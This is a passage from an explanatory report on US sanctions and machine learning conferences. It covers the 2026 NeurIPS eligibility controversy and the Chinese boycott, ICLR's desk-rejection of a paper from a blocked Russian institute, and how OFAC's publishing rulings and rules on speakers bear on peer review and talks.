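# Governing open machine learning research when sanctioned military laboratories share its conferences

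## What are machine learning conferences, and what does it mean for a laboratory to be sanctioned?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by learning from data, and it underlies most of what people now call artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field publish mainly at annual conferences, not in journals as biologists and historians usually do. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The papers are free to read online. Authors often release their code, data and model weights as well. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and adapt it.

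Researchers at Chinese military universities submit papers to the same machine learning conferences as researchers at Stanford or Google, and the US military pays for much of the university research in the field. The United States has put many foreign laboratories on lists that restrict Americans' dealings with those laboratories. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a policy that seemed to exclude researchers at far more institutions than US law required, and it apologised four days later (The Transmitter, 2026).

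### From submission to proceedings

Each author of a paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026 needs a profile on OpenReview, the website where the conference conducts its reviewing. Under the main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), the profile must show the author's current affiliations, because the system uses affiliations from the last three years to keep colleagues from reviewing one another's work. Affiliations are public, and authors enter them themselves, so the organisers have the authors' word for where every paper comes from.

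Under double-blind review, reviewers and authors do not learn each other's identities, so authors remove their names from the paper, whose main text may run to nine pages, and from any code they attach. They may still post the paper under their own names on a preprint server, usually arXiv, which is a public archive of papers that need not have been reviewed. NeurIPS permits this before and during review and only instructs its reviewers not to go looking for the preprint. Many authors post the preprint, often with the code, around the day they submit, so the work is public months before the conference makes a decision. When reviewers compare a submission with earlier work, they treat preprints the same as published papers.

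In 2026 the reviews reached authors in July. Authors then had up to 10,000 characters to answer each one, and the reviewers discussed the answers with an area chair, a more senior researcher who recommends acceptance or rejection. If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final "camera-ready" version with their names, a statement of who funded the work and, if they follow the handbook's advice, links to their code. NeurIPS publishes the paper in its proceedings and makes the reviews public. At least one author has to register for the meeting in person, and the organisers may withdraw the acceptance if nobody comes to present. A rejected paper is left off the programme, but its preprint stays online.

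NeurIPS also does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal. This rule is based on the paper's purpose, not the author's employer.

### Who runs the venues

The NeurIPS conference dates from 1987 and is run by an American foundation, which NeurIPS (2026) describes as a non-profit corporation. The foundation's president works at the Salk Institute in California, and most other members listed in NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* work for American universities or for companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta, though there are members from Israel, Canada, Taiwan and South Korea. The International Machine Learning Society runs ICML, and ICLR has its own non-profit body.

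OpenReview is a charity in Newton Highlands, Massachusetts, according to Charity Navigator's *OpenReview Foundation*. It serves NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and most of the other leading conferences. In 2025 it handled more than 278,000 submissions for over 1,300 conferences and workshops, according to *A letter from recent supporters*, a fundraising appeal. The NeurIPS board gave it $500,000, and NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* calls it the backbone of the conference's peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv at Los Alamos in 1991. It now holds over three million articles and receives about 24,000 more each month. Cornell University housed it until 1 July 2026, when it became an independent non-profit corporation under Delaware law.

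The nationality of these bodies matters because US sanctions bind "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, organisations set up under US law, and anyone on US soil. NeurIPS 2026 holds its main meeting in Sydney, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, but an American foundation has the same legal duties in Australia as at home. A restriction on OpenReview alone would affect nearly every leading conference in the field, including those whose organisers live outside the US.

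### Four lists

Journalists and researchers use "sanctioned" for institutions on any of several US lists, and the lists do very different things.

| List | Who keeps it | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons) | Treasury, through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | Almost any dealing between a US person and the listed party | Kharkevich Institute, Moscow |
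| Entity List | Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security | Exporting controlled goods, software or technology to the listed party without a licence | National University of Defense Technology, Changsha |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury, through OFAC | Buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities | Huawei Investment & Holding |
| Section 1286 list | Department of War, the new name of the Defense Department | Spending the department's money on fundamental research done with the listed institution | Beihang University, Beijing |

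The SDN list is the severe one, because OFAC freezes any property a listed party has within US jurisdiction and bars US persons from nearly all transactions with it. The list includes laboratories as well as banks and arms dealers. For example, OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* shows that the Kharkevich Institute, whose full name is the Institute for Information Transmission Problems of the Russian Academy of Sciences, is blocked under a Russia programme.

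The Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), an organisation is added when specific facts suggest that it acts, or may come to act, against US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send it items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, then faces "additional license requirements" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). Americans may still buy from a listed organisation. For the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), China's foremost military university, every item subject to the EAR requires a licence, which the government is presumed to refuse, according to a compilation of government screening data, *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)* (2026). The same compilation draws on the SDN list and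 showed no match for NUDT there as of late April 2026, so the university is under a near-total export ban but is not a blocked institution.

People most often confuse these lists over Huawei, which some press reports have wrongly put on the SDN list. The *Sanctions List Search* labels its holding company "Non-SDN" and gives it a code for the Chinese military-industrial companies list. The mistake is easy to make because the Treasury's search page returns results from the SDN list and several milder lists together, so OFAC urges users to check the programme code beside each name. The military-industrial list bars Americans from trading in the company's securities, but they can still buy goods and services from the company or sell to it under that list, as OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* explains. Huawei is also on the separate Entity List, so exports to it need a licence. The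 first companies that OFAC (2021) named to the military-industrial list included China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned group that makes military electronics.

The 1286 list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2019, applies to people who receive Department of War funding. Since the start of the 2026 fiscal year, the department may not fund fundamental research (roughly, research whose results are meant for open publication) that involves collaboration with a listed institution or use of its equipment, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. The ban extends to all employees of the universities that receive the money. The department counts 130 institutions on the list, all in China, Russia and Iran. The list goes well beyond military academies and includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University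 and the University of Science and Technology of China. For Tsinghua University, it covers only a centre for security and strategy.

The department also keeps a list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of a later act. The list mainly affects defence contracting. It is distinct from the Treasury's securities list, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) that companies on the department's list run a higher risk of being added to the Treasury's.

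### Military laboratories and civilian ones

The institutions that worry the U.S. government most belong to, or work with, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The clearest example is NUDT, a military university under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. A lieutenant general has been its president since 2019. It has about 15,700 students and traces its history to a military engineering academy founded in 1953.

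The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are harder to classify as military or civilian. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. All seven are public universities under China's industry ministry, outside the PLA's own system of academies, but they have long-standing ties to the defence industry and are on the 1286 list.

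China has tried for decades to bring its civilian and military sectors closer together. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state firms to make civilian products. The strategy of military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made a pillar of defence policy, is meant to let the PLA draw on the whole civilian economy, including universities and start-ups. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, covers this history and examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners, including CETC, were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state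 ownership, and some universities with no well-documented military links won work with clear military uses. The vast majority of these companies and research institutions were not under US sanctions.

The notices leave out classified purchases, so they cannot show the PLA's whole supply of AI. McFaul and colleagues are also unsure whether the fusion policy brought in the newer suppliers. The data do show that a laboratory can sell AI to the PLA without appearing on any US list. An institution can also be on a list while many of its staff do no military work, as at a large university like Fudan.

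China is the largest case, but the 1286 list also includes Moscow State University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Russia, and Sharif University of Technology and Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Iran. Western armed forces fund open research on a large scale. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research support university work that appears at the main conferences, American military laboratories publish papers, and the British and French defence ministries pay academics. In a statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*, Joseph Jewell, a senior Pentagon science official, called universities "critical partners" in the department's research programmes. A rule against all military involvement in machine learning conferences would therefore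 exclude much American work as well as Chinese work.

### What a rule could act on

Proposals to restrict open research often treat four activities as one, though they differ in who would have to obey the restrictions and what the other side would lose.

*Reading papers* requires no one's permission. Proceedings and preprints are on the open web, so a student at NUDT can download the same file as a student in Boston. None of the four lists prohibits a listed institution from reading them. Preventing that would mean keeping papers off the open web, which would shut out every other reader too.

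*Presenting papers* depends on services from the conference's organisers, who review the work, publish it in the proceedings and give its authors a place on the programme. The SDN list limits the services that blocked institutions can receive. Organisers know the affiliations that authors declare, so they could refuse papers from those institutions. If they did, the authors would lose feedback, prestige and contacts, and everyone else would lose the chance to see their work there.

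*Working together* covers joint papers, shared laboratories, visiting students and common grants. Collaborators share much that never appears in the published paper, such as why an experiment failed or how to tune a system. The 1286 rule applies to this kind of sharing. According to the Jerusalem Post, the department went further in August 2026 and told 30 American universities to audit their foreign collaborations within two weeks and end the problematic ones.

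*Receiving artefacts* means getting a working thing, such as a chip or a set of model weights. The Entity List is aimed mainly at such transfers. Chips must be made, sold and shipped, so a government can intervene at several points. A company can decide who gets its model weights while it keeps them on its own servers, but once it posts them for download they spread as freely as a preprint.

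## What happened when NeurIPS and ICLR applied US sanctions?

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation published that year's conference handbook, which included a new paragraph on who could submit papers. The organisers have since replaced the wording, but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for AI practitioners, reproduces the original. The foundation wrote that it had to comply with US "sanctions and trade restrictions", and that these prohibited it from providing "services" to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". It counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, so it would not accept or publish submissions from those institutions. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submission to sanctions compliance, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

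The foundation linked to a US government search tool instead of defining a sanctioned institution, and researchers who followed the link found many regular contributors there. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the database included large Chinese telecommunications firms and AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. In a newspaper commentary, *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (2026), Wang Feiyue put the number of Chinese entities shut out at more than 800, though any such count depends on the database searched.

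### Which database the handbook linked to

Press accounts disagree about which sanctions tool NeurIPS meant. The Transmitter and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* identify it as OFAC's Sanctions List Search, which covers the Treasury's lists. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* describes a database that also contained the Commerce Department's Entity List, and names Tencent and Huawei among the companies affected. That description better fits the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the lists of several departments. NeurIPS referred only to "a US government sanctions tool".

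Whether the first rule ever applied to China's military universities depends on which database it used. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC appear in OFAC's search tool because they are on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. NUDT's export ban comes from the Commerce Department, and the Seven Sons are on the Department of War's 1286 list, so OFAC's tool should not have turned up those listings. Under the wider database, the rule would have excluded at least NUDT.

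NeurIPS is much more likely to have linked to OFAC's tool than to the other database. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* quotes the deleted passage at length and names the link. The correction also suggests this, because NeurIPS now promises to consider institutions that the government has categorised as "Non-SDN", the label OFAC's tool puts on entries from its milder lists. The organisers would have had little reason to mention that label if they had sent people to another database.

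Few people in China read the rule that narrowly at the time, and the phrase "trade restrictions" gave them some reason not to. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) listed Chinese institutions under various US sanctions, including Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Huawei, the drone maker DJI and SMIC.

### The boycott and the apology

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society of the country's computer scientists, responded on 25 March by accusing NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange. It called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference and to refuse to review for it. The federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended venues if the conference did not correct its mistake promptly. Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) carries the text of the statement.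 Chinese universities often consult the catalogue when they judge a researcher's publications, so removal could have hurt NeurIPS for longer than a one-year boycott.

Researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not referee for NeurIPS that year, The Transmitter reported. WIRED counted at least six scholars who publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had done the job every year since 2020. Another, Yuliang Xiu of Westlake University in China, pointed out that some of the sanctioned companies had long sponsored the conference.

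The organisers first defended the rule as a matter of "legal requirements" that bound the foundation, and told researchers they were seeking legal advice. Their short response on X on 26 March contained no explicit apology.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, joined in. CAST's *Statement* (2026) carries that date, though some accounts date the decision to the 26th. CAST stopped accepting applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026 and moved the money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects.

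NeurIPS reversed itself later the same day. Baptista reported for Reuters that the reversal came soon after the CAST announcement. NeurIPS said the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow, blamed a miscommunication with its legal team, and said it had never intended to go beyond its "mandatory compliance obligations". It apologised, and the apology was still on the conference's front page months later.

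The boycott could have influenced the policy change even if NeurIPS was also correcting a mistake. The organisers were still defending the rule three days after publishing it, so they had either not noticed the error or not yet accepted that it was one, and the protests very probably made them reconsider. Chinese researchers had the means to hurt the conference. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that the 2025 meeting relied on more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers and 1,600 volunteer area chairs, and argues that organisers can adjust to fewer submissions more easily than to fewer reviewers. According to a count by The Economist, cited by WIRED, about half of the 2025 papers came from researchers with a Chinese academic background. But NeurIPS dropped only the part of the rule that it says the law never required, and conceded nothing on the SDN list.

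### The first rule and the present one

Under the current text of *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses submissions from anyone on the SDN list and from any person or institution that it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The same wording was on the site in September 2026, and the latest handbook still directs authors to a statement of eligibility.

The correction narrowed the rule to one list, which removes Huawei, SMIC and most of the other Chinese companies that caused the dispute. But it arguably also widened the rule. In March the foundation had written of individuals "representing" a sanctioned institution, and it now also turns away those "affiliated" with one. A doctoral student who spends a day a week at a blocked institute does not represent it in any ordinary sense, but is certainly affiliated with it. NeurIPS does not define "affiliated", and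 it does not tell authors whether a post they left last year counts or whether one affiliated co-author out of nine disqualifies a paper.

The text also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, and the link in the handbook repeats the mistake. The error is harmless in itself, but it suggests that nobody with a close knowledge of sanctions checked the correction. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for exemptions. He thought it would have been useful even to admit that they had not tried.

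The SDN list, which still applied after the reversal, covers research institutes as well as terrorists, drug traffickers and criminal groups. Press reports of the reversal described it as a tool against the latter three, which is how the Treasury often uses it, and so made the restriction sound remote from science. Three weeks after the NeurIPS apology, a group of machine learning researchers lost a place at ICLR because the list includes research institutes.

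### The ICLR rejection

The paper was *cadrille*, by Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and seven colleagues. It describes a model that rebuilds computer-aided design (CAD) files, which engineers use to describe parts precisely enough to edit and manufacture them. The model takes a point cloud (a set of measured points on an object's surface), photographs from several angles or a written description, and produces Python code that generates the CAD model. The researchers trained it first on a large set of computer-generated examples, then with reinforcement learning, in which a program automatically checked the model's output and rewarded better reconstructions. With this second stage, the model set new records on three difficult datasets, one of them made from real objects.

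Machine Heart, a Chinese AI news outlet, reports in *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* (2026) that five reviewers gave the paper scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6, and the area chair recommended acceptance. On 26 January 2026 ICLR accepted it as an oral, a talk that conferences reserve for a small share of papers. On 18 April the programme chairs desk-rejected it, meaning that they turned it down on administrative grounds regardless of the reviews. They had noticed that the authors listed a blocked Russian institute as the place where they did the work. ICLR is registered in the United States, and the chairs explained that they had to follow US law.

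Machine Heart took the story from a social media post, and the other records confirm only part of it. ICLR's page for the paper listed it as an oral, as does Kolodiazhnyi's preprint of *cadrille* (2025), last revised in February 2026, but both records predate the rejection. The account is probably right in outline, because it gives specific dates, scores and reasons and fits the law that the chairs cited.

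Machine Heart probably names the wrong institute. It identifies RAIRI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for artificial intelligence. OpenSanctions, a public database that combines government sanctions lists, lists that institute separately from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), a non-profit at a different Moscow address. Several of the paper's authors, including Vladislav Kurenkov, have published from AIRI, and the two names are easy to confuse. The mistake would not change the outcome, since OFAC lists both. A copy of AIRI's entry at AI Analytics places it on the SDN list under the Russia programme and gives no reason for the listing. The US Treasury has said that one large round of Russian designations, which included companies working on artificial intelligence, was aimed at firms critical to Russia's defence industry.

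Some commentators accused the authors of hiding their affiliation because it appeared on the preprint but not on the submission. The accusation is weak, since double-blind review keeps institutions off a paper until its final version. The preprint had been online under the authors' names since May 2025, including while the paper was under review. A check at submission would have spared five reviewers their work and the authors a public reversal almost twelve weeks after the paper was accepted.

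Because of the rejection, the authors lost their talk and their place in the proceedings. The research remained available because the preprint stayed online and its abstract links to the code. The chairs rejected the paper solely because of the institute, and they would have had to reject a paper from it on any subject.

### Earlier cases

NeurIPS may have rejected accepted Russian papers before ICLR did. Wang writes that people accused NeurIPS in 2025 of using Russian scholars' institutional ties as grounds to reject papers it had already accepted. Machine Heart cites a Russian AI researcher, posting as @kefirski, who wrote that sanctions had affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025. Neither account identifies a paper, and one may derive from the other. The claim is still plausible because, according to Baptista, NeurIPS already refused submissions from entities on the SDN list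 before 2026, and NeurIPS describes its corrected policy as consistent with its past practice. If so, the foundation had applied the narrow rule for some time, and few people noticed until it published a broad one that affected China.

Chinese researchers remembered a different precedent from 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body and major publisher of journals and conference proceedings, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The CCF protested then much as it did in 2026. The IEEE's concern was that reviewers at Huawei would read other people's unpublished work, because export rules restrict the technology that can reach a listed company. NeurIPS had the reverse concern, that reviewing a blocked party's papers would provide it with a service, which sanctions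 restrict.

The two disputes also ended differently. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* recounts that the Commerce Department settled the IEEE case by clarifying that its export rules did not restrict peer review. OFAC issued no such clarification in 2026. Instead, the foundation reinterpreted its own duties, and it could do so again if its lawyers became more cautious or OFAC began to enforce the sanctions more strictly.

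### Whether the rule keeps out military laboratories

The present rule treats three of the best-known listed institutions as follows.

| Institution | Main US listings | Rule of 23 March | Present rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT, China's foremost military university | Entity List; no match on the SDN list in April 2026 | Unclear: probably absent from the linked tool, but under "trade restrictions" | Admitted |
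| Huawei, telecommunications company | Entity List; Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies ("Non-SDN") | Barred | Admitted |
| AIRI, Russian non-profit AI institute | SDN list, Russia programme | Barred | Barred |

The rule therefore allows an officer at NUDT to submit a paper to NeurIPS 2026 but bars a civilian at AIRI from doing so. The Seven Sons and the defence electronics group CETC also remain eligible unless OFAC blocks them. The rule excludes institutions that OFAC has blocked, whether or not they are military. Against Chinese institutions with military ties, the US government has mostly used export, investment and funding restrictions rather than blocking sanctions. The rule does exclude some institutions that serve armed forces, but only because they are on the SDN list.

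The conference's ban on research intended mainly to make weapons more lethal comes closer to a test for military work. But an NUDT paper on a general method for training networks on less data would easily pass, however useful the method might be to the PLA.

### After the apology

In mid-April The Wire China found that CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers, even though NeurIPS had changed its position. The measure is narrower than some reports suggested, since CAST's statement covers only applications for projects that it funds itself. CAST will also still recognise the "academic influence" of a Chinese scholar's NeurIPS paper if the relevant national society evaluates it fairly. A researcher whose salary and grants come from elsewhere might formally lose little.

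Informal pressure may have mattered more. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he had not decided whether to submit, and that his co-authors in other regions and companies had different constraints. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair said many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. National bodies including CAST had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those meetings more competitive. These accounts come from two anonymous scientists who spoke before the May submission deadline, and some researchers who planned to stay away may have changed their minds.

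There appears to be no public count of 2026 submissions or registrations by country, so people outside the foundation can't yet tell how many Chinese researchers acted on the boycott. The conference runs from 6 to 13 December across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS had waiting lists for Sydney and Atlanta and later reopened registration for the remaining places, but this doesn't show who stayed away. The organising committee listed on the conference's website includes people at Chinese institutions, including a tutorial chair at Peking University and a datasets track chair at the financial technology company Ant Group. The affiliations on the accepted papers will be the first good evidence of the boycott's effect, although a fall in the Chinese share could also result from travel costs, visas or a move to other conferences.

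## What does US sanctions law require of a conference?

NeurIPS and ICLR both cited US law as their reason for refusing papers from blocked institutions. The law is more permissive about papers than the NeurIPS rule suggests. Congress has barred the president from using sanctions to stop the exchange of information, and in 2004 the Treasury told an American publisher that it could review and copy-edit papers from embargoed countries. The Treasury does not appear to have said publicly whether the same holds for a research institute blocked under its Russia programme, so cautious organisers have a reason to refuse. The law is stricter about talks and attendance, and in August 2026 it became much stricter for people who live in Iran.

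### The exemption for information

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency block foreign property and forbid transactions. During the Cold War, presidents had used older sanctions powers to cut Americans off from foreign books and newspapers, according to Just Security's *Treasury's Reversal on Sanctions Authority Is a Victory for Free Speech*. Congress therefore wrote exceptions for speech into the act, and strengthened them in 1988 with an amendment by Representative Howard Berman and again in 1994.

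Under the Berman Amendment, the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films and news wire feeds, and a finished paper clearly qualifies. A separate clause protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

In its regulations, OFAC interprets the amendment as not exempting material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", or Americans' "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing material. An American publisher may therefore buy a finished Iranian novel but needs other permission to commission or rewrite one. A conference paper is hard to classify under this rule because it is complete enough to read when submitted but usually changes before publication.

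### The rulings from 2003 to 2016

The IEEE, the engineers' association that later barred Huawei's reviewers, raised the question more than two years before OFAC settled it. It had tried to pay for a conference venue in Tehran and learned that the payment would break sanctions law, so it began asking which of its other activities might do the same. *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (Physics Today, 2004) reports that the IEEE kept sending Iranian manuscripts to reviewers but stopped editing them. In one year it published about 30 papers from Iran exactly as submitted.

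In a reply to the IEEE on 30 September 2003, quoted by the American Historical Association, OFAC said that reordering paragraphs or correcting grammar in an Iranian manuscript "may result in a substantively altered or enhanced product", which would require a licence. Publishers could still print camera-ready copy, and OFAC allowed peer review if reviewers did not substantively alter the manuscript themselves.

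In *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC*, Berman (2004) called the ruling "patently absurd". He argued that his amendment covered editing because editing was part of publishing. He also complained that OFAC's interpretation had endangered a book of poems by Iranian dissidents. Most American publishers had never accepted that they needed permission and had carried on editing.

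OFAC (2004) largely gave way in a second letter to the IEEE, dated 2 April. In the IEEE's review process, up to three volunteers recommend whether to publish a manuscript, and the editors pass their comments to the author. The comments might ask for more data, point out mathematical mistakes or suggest a different analysis, and a revised paper might go through a second round. OFAC concluded that none of this was a prohibited service, because reviewers do not rewrite the paper and the author decides what to change. It did not allow "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof" between an American scholar and an author in an embargoed country. It also found that the Berman exemption covered copy-editing, such as correcting grammar and laying out equations.

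Publishers were still unhappy. Allan Adler of the Association of American Publishers objected that the ruling protected only publishers that worked the way the IEEE did, and that OFAC was still claiming an authority over publishing that Congress had denied it. Others worried about the ban on joint work.

*Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, Iranian Transactions Regulations*, a rule OFAC issued at the end of 2004, met much of the second complaint by adding a general licence for publishing to each of three embargoes. A general licence is a standing permission that anyone may use without applying. These licences let Americans edit a manuscript substantively, collaborate on writing it, pay for it in advance and market it.

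The Iran licence remains in force, and its current text appears in eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*. It does not apply if a party to the publication is the Government of Iran, a term that includes the state's agencies and anyone acting on its behalf. For this licence, however, the term "does not include any academic and research institutions and their personnel", so a professor at a state university in Tehran counts as an ordinary author.

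The licence is also limited to written publications and does not permit services for developing software, so an American reviewer who helped an Iranian author debug the code attached to a paper could breach its terms. It does not override the separate export control rules.

OFAC's *Guidance on Certain Publishing Activities* (2016) interprets these licences and a similar one for Syria. Specialists disagree about its effect. Export Law Blog concluded in *OFAC Guidance To Publishers* (2016) that the guidance widened the licences, but complained that OFAC still treated editing as a service outside the Berman exemption. A commentator for TURBOFAC, a legal research database, thinks the guidance overruled the April 2004 letter and moved OFAC back towards its 2003 position (*031014-FACRL-IA-10*).

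The disagreement matters mainly for authors at institutions blocked under programmes that have no publishing licence. For an Iranian paper, the licence permits the editing whether or not the exemption does.

### Is peer review a prohibited service?

NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as services that it may not provide to blocked persons. OFAC's rulings on embargoed countries give little support for treating any of the three as a prohibited service.

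Publishing is the clearest case. NeurIPS authors prepare their own camera-ready papers, whereas a journal might typeset manuscripts itself. OFAC let publishers print camera-ready papers even in 2003, when its position was strictest. NeurIPS also does little editing of the kind OFAC objected to then.

Peer review at NeurIPS closely resembles the process that OFAC approved in 2004, because the authors choose what to change. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* raises a reasonable doubt, because the exemption protects finished work and repeated feedback is a service performed while the paper is still changing. But OFAC considered this problem in 2004, including suggested revisions and second rounds of review, and found no prohibited service unless the reviewer became something like a co-author. NeurIPS reviewers exchange arguments with authors more directly than the IEEE's did, but a few thousand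 characters of rebuttal do not make a reviewer a co-author.

No court has ruled on whether US sanctions law prohibits a conference from serving blocked institutions. If the Treasury Department's 2003 and 2004 rulings apply to those institutions as they do to embargoed countries, NeurIPS is wrong to present the prohibition as settled.

### Institutions blocked under the Russia programme

AIRI, the Moscow institute behind the rejected ICLR paper, is on the SDN list under a Russia programme. OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022), or part 587, sets the rules for the main Russia programme. There are two plausible readings of what it means for publishers.

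On the permissive reading, the Berman Amendment limits the president's power under IEEPA as a whole, so OFAC cannot use Part 587, which rests on IEEPA, to forbid what the amendment protects. In the last sentence of its April 2004 letter, OFAC also allowed the IEEE to review and copy-edit articles from "an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", a phrase that seems to reach beyond embargoed countries. OFAC has applied the exemption to listed parties elsewhere, in terrorism rules in the Code of Federal Regulations that set the familiar limit on unfinished and altered work for dealings with a "specially designated terrorist". More recently, OFAC stated in *FAQ 1190* that limits are in place so that sanctions "do not restrict the exchange of information or informational materials".

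The cautious reading is based on the text of part 587, which exempts personal communications and official business but not informational materials, and contains no publishing licence. OFAC also states there that licences from other programmes do not carry over and that it may interpret similar wording differently from one programme to another. On this reading, if ordinary peer review needs a licence, a blocked Russian institute has none to rely on.

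The exemption's absence from part 587 looks more like unfinished drafting than a decision. OFAC issued the part in what it called "abbreviated form" and promised a fuller version, but Counsel Stack's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* still showed 43 sections in May 2026, with no publishing licence added. The definitions are in alphabetical order, and OFAC left a number "reserved" between "Government of the Russian Federation" and "Interest", where "Information" would go. The commentary in TURBOFAC's *31 CFR 589.214* draws the same inference from a similar gap in an older Russia programme. OFAC has a reason to omit the exemption from some programmes. The global terrorism rules lack it, according to TURBOFAC's *31 CFR 594.207*, because they also rest on a statute about United Nations sanctions that does not contain it. Part 587 does not list that statute among its authorities.

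The permissive reading is therefore stronger for a finished paper, because an agency cannot remove a statutory limit by leaving it out of a regulation. It is probably also right about ordinary peer review, although the 2016 guidance leaves some doubt. It is wrong about joint writing and heavy editing, which OFAC permits for Iran only by licence. The Russia programme has no equivalent licence.

NeurIPS also treats more people as blocked than the regulation does. Part 587 extends blocking to any entity at least half owned by blocked persons, but it does not block employees or students merely because their institution is blocked. A service to an employee can still benefit a blocked institute, particularly when the paper is part of the job and carries the institute's name. That reasoning applies much more clearly to a staff researcher at AIRI than to a student with a minor affiliation, but the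 NeurIPS rule excludes both.

### Talks by blocked speakers

OFAC has changed its position on talks more recently. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a non-profit that organises small political meetings in the Middle East, asked in April 2022 whether it could invite five speakers under blocking sanctions to a conference in Beirut. OFAC refused, saying that giving them an audience was a service. The foundation sued in December 2023, and in November 2024 OFAC withdrew its refusal and wrote that no licence was necessary.

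Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) lists the facts OFAC relied on. The foundation was not acting on the speakers' behalf, would make no financial transactions with them or for their benefit, and would give them no travel, lodging, fees or anything else of value. Nobody would give or receive specialised training or assistance. Just Security adds that OFAC applied its position to online events. The article's two authors worked with the winning side and naturally stress how broadly the victory applies.

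OFAC repeated the approach in December 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders* reports that OFAC told the Middle East Studies Association it could host Francesca Albanese, a blocked UN expert, at an online event.

Machine learning conferences fit these conditions badly. Speakers normally pay to register, so charging a blocked institute would be a financial transaction, and waiving the fee might count as giving something of value. The purpose of a talk is also to convey technical information, which Morgan Lewis advises Americans not to relay or receive when dealing with blocked people. ICLR therefore had a better legal case for cancelling the *cadrille* oral than for removing the paper, because its reviewers had finished months earlier and the only remaining step was to publish a paper that already existed.

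### Why an organiser might refuse anyway

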